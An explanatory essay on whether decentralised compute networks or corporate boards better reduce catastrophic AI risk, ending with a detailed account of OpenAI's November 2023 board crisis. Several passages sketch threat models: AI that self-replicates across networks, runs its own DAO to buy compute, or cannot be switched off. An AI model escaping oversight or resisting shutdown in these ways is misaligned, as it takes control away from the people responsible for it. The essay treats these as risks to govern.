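# Does decentralised governance of AI compute reduce catastrophic risk compared with corporate board control?

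## What is being compared: boards, networks and catastrophic risk

Training and running an advanced AI system takes compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them, and processing time on both. Companies own most of it, and each company's board of directors has final authority, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Some advocates of blockchain technology prefer a decentralised compute network, in which independent owners supply computing power under shared software rules, usually for payment in a digital token. They argue that such networks would make an AI catastrophe less likely. They often cite November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days. Whether they are right depends on what each arrangement lets people do with compute, and on the type of catastrophe.

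### Why compute gives a hold over AI

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a better point of intervention than AI's other technical inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one person is using its full capacity.

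Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as a town. Compute is also excludable, because the holder of a chip can cut off any user, by unplugging it if necessary. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Very few companies can make the chips.

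Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how few firms supply AI compute. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a finished AI chip, which gives 90² = 8,100. Cloud computing, the business of renting out processing time, scores only 1,410.

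Steps like ASML's and TSMC's are chokepoints, where one party can block everyone downstream. A network that spreads chips among thousands of owners changes only the downstream end of this chain, and those owners still depend on the same few suppliers for new advanced hardware. Ownership of AI chips is also more concentrated than the cloud figure suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

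This concentration is useful to regulators, but people who build decentralised networks see it as the problem. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, a paper from the company Spheroid Labs, Toth and Oprisa (2026) complain that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". They propose a training method that would let many small machines each work on one part of a model.

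Governing AI through compute still has limits. Sastry and colleagues noted that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, that some narrow models with dangerous abilities need little compute, and that a single copy of a finished model can run on relatively few chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training spread over many sites keeps scaling, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

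### What boards govern, and what they owe to whom

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a few companies have the compute to build and serve them at scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its central estimates for December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, range from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. In a broader sample of 164 models from 2025, Akimitsu counted 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones.

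Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so the parent's board has the final say. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Their boards can order staff to shut a model down, but the hardware's owners might also refuse to run it if their contracts allow.

Delaware law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, and every director must be a human being. Unless the company's own rules differ, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. The board can also hire and fire executives, according to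 *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove directors, with or without cause.

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to serve their own interests at the company's expense or to break the law for profit, and it requires them to monitor whether managers comply with regulations. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess directors who meet both duties, even if the decision turns out badly. The rule protects a board that acts in good faith and on good information, whether it halts a profitable model or lets a risky one go ahead.

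OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they weigh, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Someone injured by a model might bring an ordinary claim for damages, but could not ask a court to make the board weigh safety differently.

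Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026), the judge held that directors who sell control of the company cannot consider only the best price for shareholders. The judge also applied a lenient test to how directors balance competing interests, under which a decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The law therefore lets a board put safety ahead of profit but does little to require it.

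Companies also differ in who picks the directors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### How a decentralised compute network runs a job

A decentralised compute network uses software, payments and votes to do much of what managers and directors do in a company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes document review as a promising use for such networks because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. For example, a historian might want an AI model to summarise 50,000 old letters overnight.

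The historian submits the job and pays 100 tokens into an account from which only the network's software can release them. A token is a tradable digital unit, and a blockchain records who holds how many. A blockchain is a public log, copied across many computers, whose entries cannot be erased once people add them. The computers follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the entries, so the historian cannot spend the same 100 tokens twice.

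Three strangers take the job, one with a gaming computer and two with small racks of servers. Before joining, each had to stake some tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit. They do the summarising on their own machines because doing it on the blockchain would require every validator to repeat every step, which would be very expensive.

Validators check other people's work or transactions and help decide what the network accepts, typically after staking tokens of their own. In this network they might redo a sample of the letters, or inspect a cryptographic proof that the right program ran on the right input. If the work passes, the software pays the three owners and gives the validators a fee. If one owner sent back invented text, the software takes part of that owner's stake, a penalty known as slashing. Allen and colleagues mention that owners can also cheat by lying about a machine's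 capacity, or by passing off one machine as several small ones to earn more.

These checks test whether the machines ran the program as ordered. They don't test whether anyone should run it, so a request for help with a biological weapon could pass the same checks as a request to summarise letters. To ban such jobs, someone would have to make a rule against them.

In many networks that body is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain, often with software carrying out the result. A member's voting power usually depends on how many tokens they hold. If the historian's network has one million tokens and a founder holds 510,000 of them, the founder can outvote all the other members combined.

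### Three things that "decentralised" can mean

A network with such a founder is not decentralised under the informal definition offered by Allen and colleagues, which requires that no single entity or small cluster of entities can exert meaningful control. This is true even if strangers on several continents own the machines. Allen and colleagues note that many definitions are in circulation. "Decentralised" can mean that the hardware has many owners, that many people hold decision rights, or that anyone may take part without permission, and a system can have any of these features without the others.

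The historian's network has many owners and open entry, but one person sets the rules. Ten universities might instead have equal votes over a single data centre that one of them owns, and admit new members by invitation only. Decision rights would then be widely held, but ownership would not be, and entry would be closed. If each university brought its own data centre, ownership would be spread as well, but new members would still need an invitation.

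Spreading compute across locations can also be confused with spreading control over it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates compute at several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the compute without central coordination. xAI trained Grok 3 at a single site, while OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several but kept sole control. Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 with many contributors in many places. Yet Kryś and colleagues found that no training system was fully decentralised by mid-2025. Most still relied on a central server to combine the machines' results, or on an organisation to assign and monitor the work.

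Open entry matters most for refusing dangerous users, and spread-out decision rights for preventing rule by a single party. Showing that a network has thousands of hardware owners does not show that it lacks a ruler or that it can turn anyone away.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or irreversible seizure of power. Such harm can come about in four ways.

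In misuse, somebody deliberately uses an AI system to cause mass harm, for example by having it design a new pathogen. In loss of control, a system pursues goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct or stop it. Sastry and colleagues describe a model that hacks its way through networks like a computer worm. In an accident, a plain error causes the harm, without a malicious user or an unintended goal. An error in a model that runs a power grid might be enough. In a seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take lasting control of a state or a society.

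An arrangement that lowers one of these risks may raise another. Sastry and colleagues describe how authorities could deny compute to reckless developers, but list the concentration of power among the dangers of doing so. By contrast, Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab argue in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that spreading control over many parties reduces the risk that one compromised component causes a catastrophic failure. Kryś and colleagues write that decentralised training might limit harmful concentrations of power, but might also leave nobody able to shut down a model that is out of control or in the wrong hands.

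As an invented example, suppose that moving from boards to networks cut the chance of a seizure of power from 2% to 1% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 3%. If the other two risks stayed the same, the total risk would rise by about one percentage point (adding the chances is accurate enough when they are this small). If the chance of misuse rose only to 1.5%, the total would fall by about half a point. Evidence about one kind of catastrophe is therefore not enough to show which arrangement is safer overall.

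### Power to act and power to block

Power to act is the ability to train, run or release a system without anyone else's consent. A person with a downloaded model and enough chips to run it has this power over that model.

Power to block is the ability to prevent or halt such an action by others. A board has this power over its chief executive, and ASML has a good deal of it over anyone who wants to build a new factory for the most advanced chips.

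Spreading ownership of AI compute among many people does not by itself give them the power to block a job. In a network where software offers each job to one owner after another, an owner who distrusts a job can decline it, but the job still runs if another owner accepts. If the rules instead required six of ten named owners to approve each job, any five could stop it by refusing.

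## The argument that decentralised networks are safer

A year before OpenAI's crisis, blockchain advocates were arguing that AI would be safer under wider control, though they were thinking more about votes and records than chips. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) objected that a few profit-seeking companies decide how AI develops, so powerful systems might follow a narrow set of moral views. It proposed that decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) take over some of those decisions, with members voting on which AI projects to fund, who could use the results, and on what terms.

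Clifton and colleagues' main example is from 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare and management gave up a military contract. They note that the employees had no vote, so management could reverse the decision at any time. They think a DAO with diverse members could make an ethical policy binding on every business decision. But the employees succeeded without votes, and a DAO's members could repeal a policy as easily as they passed it. Token holders would usually have the votes, and they might care no more about weapons than Google's managers did.

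The same paper proposes using a blockchain to log every change to an AI system's data, code and training. Nobody could delete an entry, so investigators could work out what had changed before an accident, and other developers could learn from it, as happens in aviation. This would be useful, but a company could publish the same log while its board kept full control.

Clifton and colleagues acknowledged several risks. One person can open many blockchain accounts, so what looks like a majority of thousands could be a single buyer. If a DAO discovered a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human in every area, it would have to tell its voters before they could decide whether to go ahead, and any of them could leak the secret. An AI system might also run its own DAO, earn money and buy more computing power, and it would be hard to shut down. They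 add that people might not be able to shut down an AGI on a company's servers either. All three authors worked at Algovera, a group that uses blockchain voting to fund AI research. Algovera paid for the paper, which cites the group's own work as an early example of the approach.

### What crypto's advocates drew from the OpenAI crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. By the next morning, Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had posted, "If you're in AI, pivot to decentralization." The newsletter Forefront's *A Story of Decentralized Governance* reproduced the post and asked whether the world would be better or worse off if decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) governed open-source AI models, but did not answer the question.

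According to CoinGape's *Balaji Srinivasan Calls for Decentralized AI After Sam Altman's Termination* (2023), Srinivasan warned in a longer thread of a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down everything that depends on it. He said that what had happened to Altman could happen to any OpenAI customer. If a board can remove a chief executive in an afternoon, the company could presumably cut off a hospital or a start-up just as suddenly. But this is mainly a worry about reliable service. Losing access to a chatbot is not a catastrophe, and the supplier's power to cut off a customer who is trying to build a weapon is a safeguard.

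In *The Sam Altman saga reveals the need for AI transparency*, Tapscott (2023) brought the argument closer to catastrophic risk. His list of single points of failure included "a disgruntled board, a charismatic CEO or authoritarian regime", and a regime that controlled AI could use it to stay in power. He wanted networks of user-owned hardware to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which by his figures controlled three-quarters of the cloud market. Tapscott had just published a book promoting Web3, a version of the internet built on blockchains, and was a portfolio manager at the investment firm Ninepoint Partners.

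Gelderman (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman's OpenAI drama shows we need decentralised AI* that decentralisation "could have stopped OpenAI's board from ousting one individual". The post appeared on token.com, which was promoting its own collection of AI-related tokens, and included the claim that the prices of such tokens had been rising. This argument favours decentralisation only if the board was wrong to remove Altman. If the directors had good safety reasons, a system that stopped them would have made OpenAI more dangerous.

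Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was the best-known critic from the crypto world. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, quotes Buterin as saying that OpenAI had put power in an "undemocratic and unaccountable" board. Buterin regarded the structure as a well-meant check on reckless moves, but he objected that the directors used secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to leave en masse.

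Buterin has been more cautious about the remedy, despite his large stake in the success of blockchains. In early 2024 he described a single decentralised AI that other programs could trust as promising for safety but the hardest combination of crypto and AI to get right, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap*. Two years later he called voting by token holders inefficient and vulnerable to capture, as reported in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). Decentralised AI projects also did not seem ready to replace ChatGPT in November 2023, even for crypto's own developers, according to Blockworks' *Sam Altman's OpenAI exit won't stop the use of ChatGPT*.

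### The argument in five premises

These writers were mostly reacting to the news, and none of them set out a complete argument. The strongest version has five premises:

1. Control of AI by a few people is itself a route to catastrophe.
2. Corporate boards cannot reliably restrain those people.
3. Decentralised networks really do spread control over compute.
4. Spreading control prevents more dangerous acts than it permits.
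5. Networks can respond to danger in time, and people can hold someone to account for what a network does.

Moving AI from companies to networks should lower catastrophic risk if all five premises are true, but the argument fails if any one of them is false.

If control by a few people carried no special danger, networks would lose their main advantage but still bring any new risks of their own. If the danger were real but boards could contain it, the world could keep its companies and avoid the trouble of replacing them. And a network that spread its machines but not its votes would only change which few people are in control. In the historian's network, the founder with most of the tokens would make the decisions alone.

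If nobody controlled a network as a whole, nobody could use all of it to seize power, but a terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen would need only one willing owner with enough chips. The network would be safer overall only if the lower risk of a power grab outweighed the higher risk of terrorism.

Even a network that stopped more harm than it allowed would need a way to respond quickly to emergencies. Its members might easily defeat a takeover by their founder but need two weeks to vote on halting a model that was copying itself onto other people's computers. The network would also need a way to hold its members accountable. Directors who might lose their jobs or face a lawsuit have a motive to be careful, while an anonymous token holder may have much less to lose.

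The argument depends on all five premises, which makes it weaker than it may sound. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are probably not independent and decentralised networks could be safer for some other reason.

The early advocates defended the claim that concentrated control is dangerous much better than the claim that decentralised networks are safer. Clifton and colleagues argued that too few people control AI and that companies do not reliably restrain themselves. They assumed that DAOs would spread control, then gave reasons why a DAO might not. Their audit trail would help with accountability, but an AI system that nobody could shut down would prevent a timely response. Gelderman relied almost entirely on the argument that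 boards are unreliable. Tapscott also argued that concentrated control is dangerous and that networks could spread control more widely. Neither Gelderman nor Tapscott asked whether a network would make compute easier for dangerous users to get, or who would stop those users.

### Long's case for shared training

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) considers the balance between harms prevented and harms permitted. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops the kind of system the paper recommends. In protocol learning, many people train one model together over the internet, and each receives a share of ownership in proportion to the compute they contribute. The model stays split among their machines, which is meant to stop anyone from extracting a complete copy.

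Long argues that control by a few is dangerous, using AI tutors as an example. If students everywhere learned from tutors built on a handful of models, the owners of those models could shape what a generation believed, including what it believed about powerful companies. This influence would be gradual and well short of a seizure of power, but it could make one easier. Long says little about boards themselves and objects instead to competition, which pushes companies to take risks for fear that a rival will get ahead.

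The first benefit Long claims is less racing between developers. If a pooled network could gather more compute than any single company, developers would do better to join it than to compete with it. This depends on the network really being larger, and on there being one dominant network, since two could race each other as companies do. Long's payment scheme would also add some pressure. Contributors would profit most from building the most useful model at the lowest cost. Long presents this incentive as an advantage, but time spent on safety tests would add to the cost.

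Shared ownership is the benefit most relevant to concentrated power. A small country that could not afford to train a frontier model could contribute the chips it had and gain some say over a shared one. Long accepts that contributors with more compute would have more influence, and that the owners of large data centres could join. If all the world's AI compute went into one such network, and each contributor received a matching share of the model, the five companies that own about 71% of the compute would hold about 71% of the model. A country that supplied 0.5% of the compute would have more say than it has as a customer today, but it could not block anything by itself.

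Companies usually keep their training methods secret, so users cannot check whether a model has acquired dangerous behaviour, either by accident or because someone planted it. Under protocol learning, the data, the algorithms and any later changes would be public, and Long writes that this would remove the whole category of risk. That claim is too strong, because even full knowledge of how a model was trained does not show what it will do in every situation. Clifton and colleagues list poor transparency among the problems that decentralised AI shares with centralised AI. Long also warns that malicious contributors could alter a model by submitting false calculations, which would not appear in the published data and methods. Publication would also make the methods available to everyone, including a hostile state that has plenty of chips and lacks only the know-how.

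The last benefit is that changing the model would require collective consent. Anyone who downloads an ordinary open model can retrain it privately to remove its safeguards. If nobody could extract the shared model, anyone who wanted a more dangerous version would have to persuade the other owners. This is the clearest way in which Long's system would give people the power to block misuse. But it works only if the model really cannot be extracted, which Long presents as a design goal with the technical details still to come, and if the owners would refuse a profitable but dangerous change.

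Long weighs these benefits against the no-off problem, the difficulty of halting a model when no single party can switch it off, and calls it the most significant long-term risk of protocol learning. Long largely concedes the critics' point about responding to danger in time. The paper still concludes that the approach lowers risk overall, but it does not estimate the size of the benefits or of this risk. It gives reasons to think that spreading control prevents some dangerous acts, but readers must judge for themselves whether it prevents more than it permits.

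### Goertzel's seven conditions

Ben Goertzel made the most detailed version of the argument in a two-part essay in 2026. He is building Hyperon, a framework for AGI, and ASI:Chain, a blockchain for running it on machines around the world. He also heads the AI network SingularityNET, the ASI Alliance and a company called TrueAGI, according to DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he admits to having "my own horse" in the race, and in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he says he expects the network's early builders to be able to profit from their position.

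Goertzel was responding to Anthropic, which wanted the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, and to OpenAI, which wanted the United States to lead it. He argues that whether slowing down or centralising is safe or dangerous depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. His goal is only that AI never destroy humanity or do it terrible harm, which is more modest than making AI share human values.

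Goertzel's argument depends on whether AGI will need a giant data centre, a chokepoint where governments could find it and limit what it does. If AGI can run on ordinary scattered machines, governments will not have that control, and Goertzel concludes that the only choice left is which decentralised system to have. He designed Hyperon for such machines, but he has not shown that AGI will be possible on them, and the leading developers each use vast numbers of chips. If AGI does need that much hardware, the chokepoint will remain and centralised control will still be an option. If Hyperon does achieve AGI on scattered machines, it will remove a safeguard that compute governance relies on.

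Goertzel says that nobody knows how suddenly AI will advance once it starts to improve itself, but he thinks people could follow Hyperon's progress more easily than that of today's leading models, whose goals they must mostly infer from behaviour. Hyperon combines neural networks with explicit logic, so an inspector could read its chains of reasoning and the small programs it writes to improve itself. These advantages come from the way Hyperon reasons, so a company could gain most of them by running the same software in its own data centre, although a public network would also let outsiders inspect it.

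Forkability is how easily someone can make a fork, a copy that continues under different rules or owners. Goertzel thinks a published model is too easy to fork, because anyone can copy it and train away its safeguards. He argues that a copy of Hyperon would lose the shared knowledge, cooperating programs and reputation records that made the original powerful, and he adds a cryptographic design meant to make copying harder still. Lead-scaling is whether the full network would keep improving faster than any breakaway group. He expects that it would, since every new participant would add to the network's knowledge. Both expectations are untested at scale. His team was still rolling out ASI:Chain when he wrote, so no large network of this kind had yet had to stay ahead of a hostile copy.

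The balance of offence and defence depends on whether an early lead in AI helps attackers more than defenders. Thousands of people watching an open network might notice a cyberattack quickly and repair the damage together. Goertzel accepts that this would not work against an engineered pathogen, because nobody can recall it once it is released.

The last condition, stewardship, is that those in charge want what is good for people and are competent enough to achieve it under pressure. Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own dominance, whereas a network would pursue a blend of its participants' aims. This oversimplifies OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations whose directors must consider more than shareholders' interests. A blend of participants' aims could also leave out the interests of everyone who does not participate.

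He knows that the richest token holders could take over the voting, so he wants to give more weight to members with good reputations and set constitutional limits on what a majority may do. In the interview with DL Research, he also mentions time locks, which delay a change so that people can object. The delay would help against a hasty takeover, but it could hold up an urgent repair unless the rules made an exception.

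Goertzel concedes three weaknesses. First, an attacker may need only a brief advantage in one field, while defenders must be ready in all of them. He imagines a group whose AGI is one-tenth as intelligent as the global network's but can still design a pathogen that kills most of humanity while the group waits in a bunker. He replies that keeping AGI secret inside a company would not reliably prevent this either, because spies and rival engineers would eventually reproduce it. Second, he accepts that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it. Third, he accepts that nobody has solved governance capture, and he calls a robust collective government for the network "a design goal, not a guarantee".

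These concessions leave important parts of the argument unproven. The pathogen and hostile-state cases leave open whether spreading control prevents more dangerous acts than it permits, and governance capture leaves open whether networks spread control at all. Goertzel also writes in the second part of the essay that the world would still need working human governance while AGI developed into something far more intelligent. Without it, a network might not respond to danger in time. He says much more about how members could inspect and challenge the network than about whom its victims could hold responsible.

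Goertzel argues that a decentralised network would be the safest available option if people could see what its AI was doing, nobody could usefully copy it, it stayed ahead of its rivals, and its members governed it well. He writes that decentralisation "doesn't, in itself, fully solve anything", and that it avoids some dangers while remaining open to others. He considers an uncoordinated mass of ordinary open models dangerous, because any bad actor can take one and nobody can see inside it. If the network that summarised the historian's letters ran a model of that sort for anyone who paid, Goertzel's argument would be no reason to think it safer than a company.

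## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 as a test

Srinivasan, Tapscott and Gelderman drew their lessons from the OpenAI crisis before the public knew much about why the directors had acted. Since then, a law firm has reviewed the dismissal, and most of the people involved have testified under oath. Their accounts make it possible to ask what failed and whether a decentralised network would have done better.

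### The board and its legal powers

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Microsoft owned a minority share of that company, and a holding company owned the rest on behalf of the nonprofit, the staff and other investors. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) explained that investors could earn a capped profit but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, which hired and fired the chief executive. Altman had largely designed this structure to raise billions of dollars without letting a big technology company control AGI.

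The board had six members. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, but Sutskever had a stake by the time he left the company in 2024.

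The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or a warning. With six directors, removal took four votes, so if Altman and Brockman stood together, all four of the others had to agree. The board had nine directors until three left earlier in 2023, and removal would then have taken five votes. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of sworn questioning in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

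A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that such a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer was a paid witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but the law firm OpenAI hired also concluded that the directors had acted within their powers.

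### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the directors dismissed Altman by video call. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company later that day. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

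The news surprised even senior managers. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not been responding to malfeasance or to anything about OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Albergotti (2023) published the memo in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*.

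Sutskever testified in his deposition that when the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. He said the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and letting Anthropic's leaders take charge. Sutskever opposed the merger but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

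Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the directors appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati had been trying to bring Altman back, and Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) promised their new research team "the resources needed for their success".

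On Monday OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The usual count is 745 signatures from 770 employees, or 96.8%. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times report, gives 747 by the end of the day, or 97.0%. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but a few invalid signatures would still leave a large majority.

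Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Some investors considered suing the board. On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, with Sutskever voting in favour. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

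### Who held the compute

OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, as Kahn reported, and it could not easily move because the chips it needed were scarce everywhere. Its contract also barred it from taking its technology to the few other cloud companies with enough compute to train such models, according to Semafor. Albergotti reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of it came in instalments of processing time. If the partnership collapsed, Microsoft had the right to keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers.

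On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft could carry on developing the technology itself if OpenAI disappeared. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said. He was trying to reassure customers, so he had a motive to exaggerate, and many of the people he would have needed still worked for OpenAI. But his claims about compute and legal rights match what Kahn and Albergotti had reported over the weekend.

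Microsoft had sought this position. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* describes a 2022 email in which Nadella told his lieutenants that spending so much on OpenAI made no sense without "control of destiny". He wanted a new agreement that would give Microsoft OpenAI's know-how as well as its products.

Kahn noted that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and could do great damage before OpenAI's lawyers got to court. There is no public evidence that he made such a threat, and he said repeatedly that Microsoft would keep working with OpenAI whoever ran it. He may not have needed to threaten anything, because if the staff had left, the directors would have kept their legal authority over a company with few people to build its models, while its former employees built new ones for Microsoft, which owned the data centres.

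The board could therefore block what Altman did at OpenAI, but not what he did elsewhere. Even if the directors had been right that he could not be trusted with advanced AI, refusing to reinstate him would have moved him and most of his colleagues to a company with far more compute, where the nonprofit had no authority.

### What the review and the trial added

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, but that the directors had acted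 in haste, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. It concluded that the board had been free to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI never released a full report. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that many current and former employees were shocked by the lack of disclosure. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the review, but someone with direct knowledge of the matter called this a lie. OpenAI's summary therefore shows what the board was willing to publish, but outsiders cannot check its conclusions against the evidence.

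More evidence came out in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to a jury in California in April 2026. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Altman's dismissal was a side issue, but several witnesses described it.

Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, CBS News reported. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. She had joined the board believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors, but that structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Murati accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman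 sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering proof of Altman's dishonesty (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The resulting 52-page memo to the independent directors accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

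The deposition revealed a serious weakness in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, because he said it "didn't occur to" him. He had thought he knew whether Altman had tried to avoid a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, but later realised that his knowledge was second-hand. Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo are therefore not independent of each other. Toner and McCauley had dealt with Altman themselves, so their accounts add more.

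On the other side, Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and testified that nobody had ever explained to him what Altman had been less than candid about. Taylor, who still chairs the board, said Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. All of these witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever held about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, which gave him a reason not to damage the company, but he had also founded a competing laboratory.

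On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether Altman had deceived the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

### The case that central control was the danger

Blockchain advocates saw the crisis as four people making decisions that could affect the whole world. The Anthropic talks support that view more strongly than anything the advocates knew at the time. Over one weekend, a handful of directors considered putting OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI developers, under one management. OpenAI's staff, its users and governments had no say. If Anthropic had been more interested, the deal might have gone much further before anyone could object.

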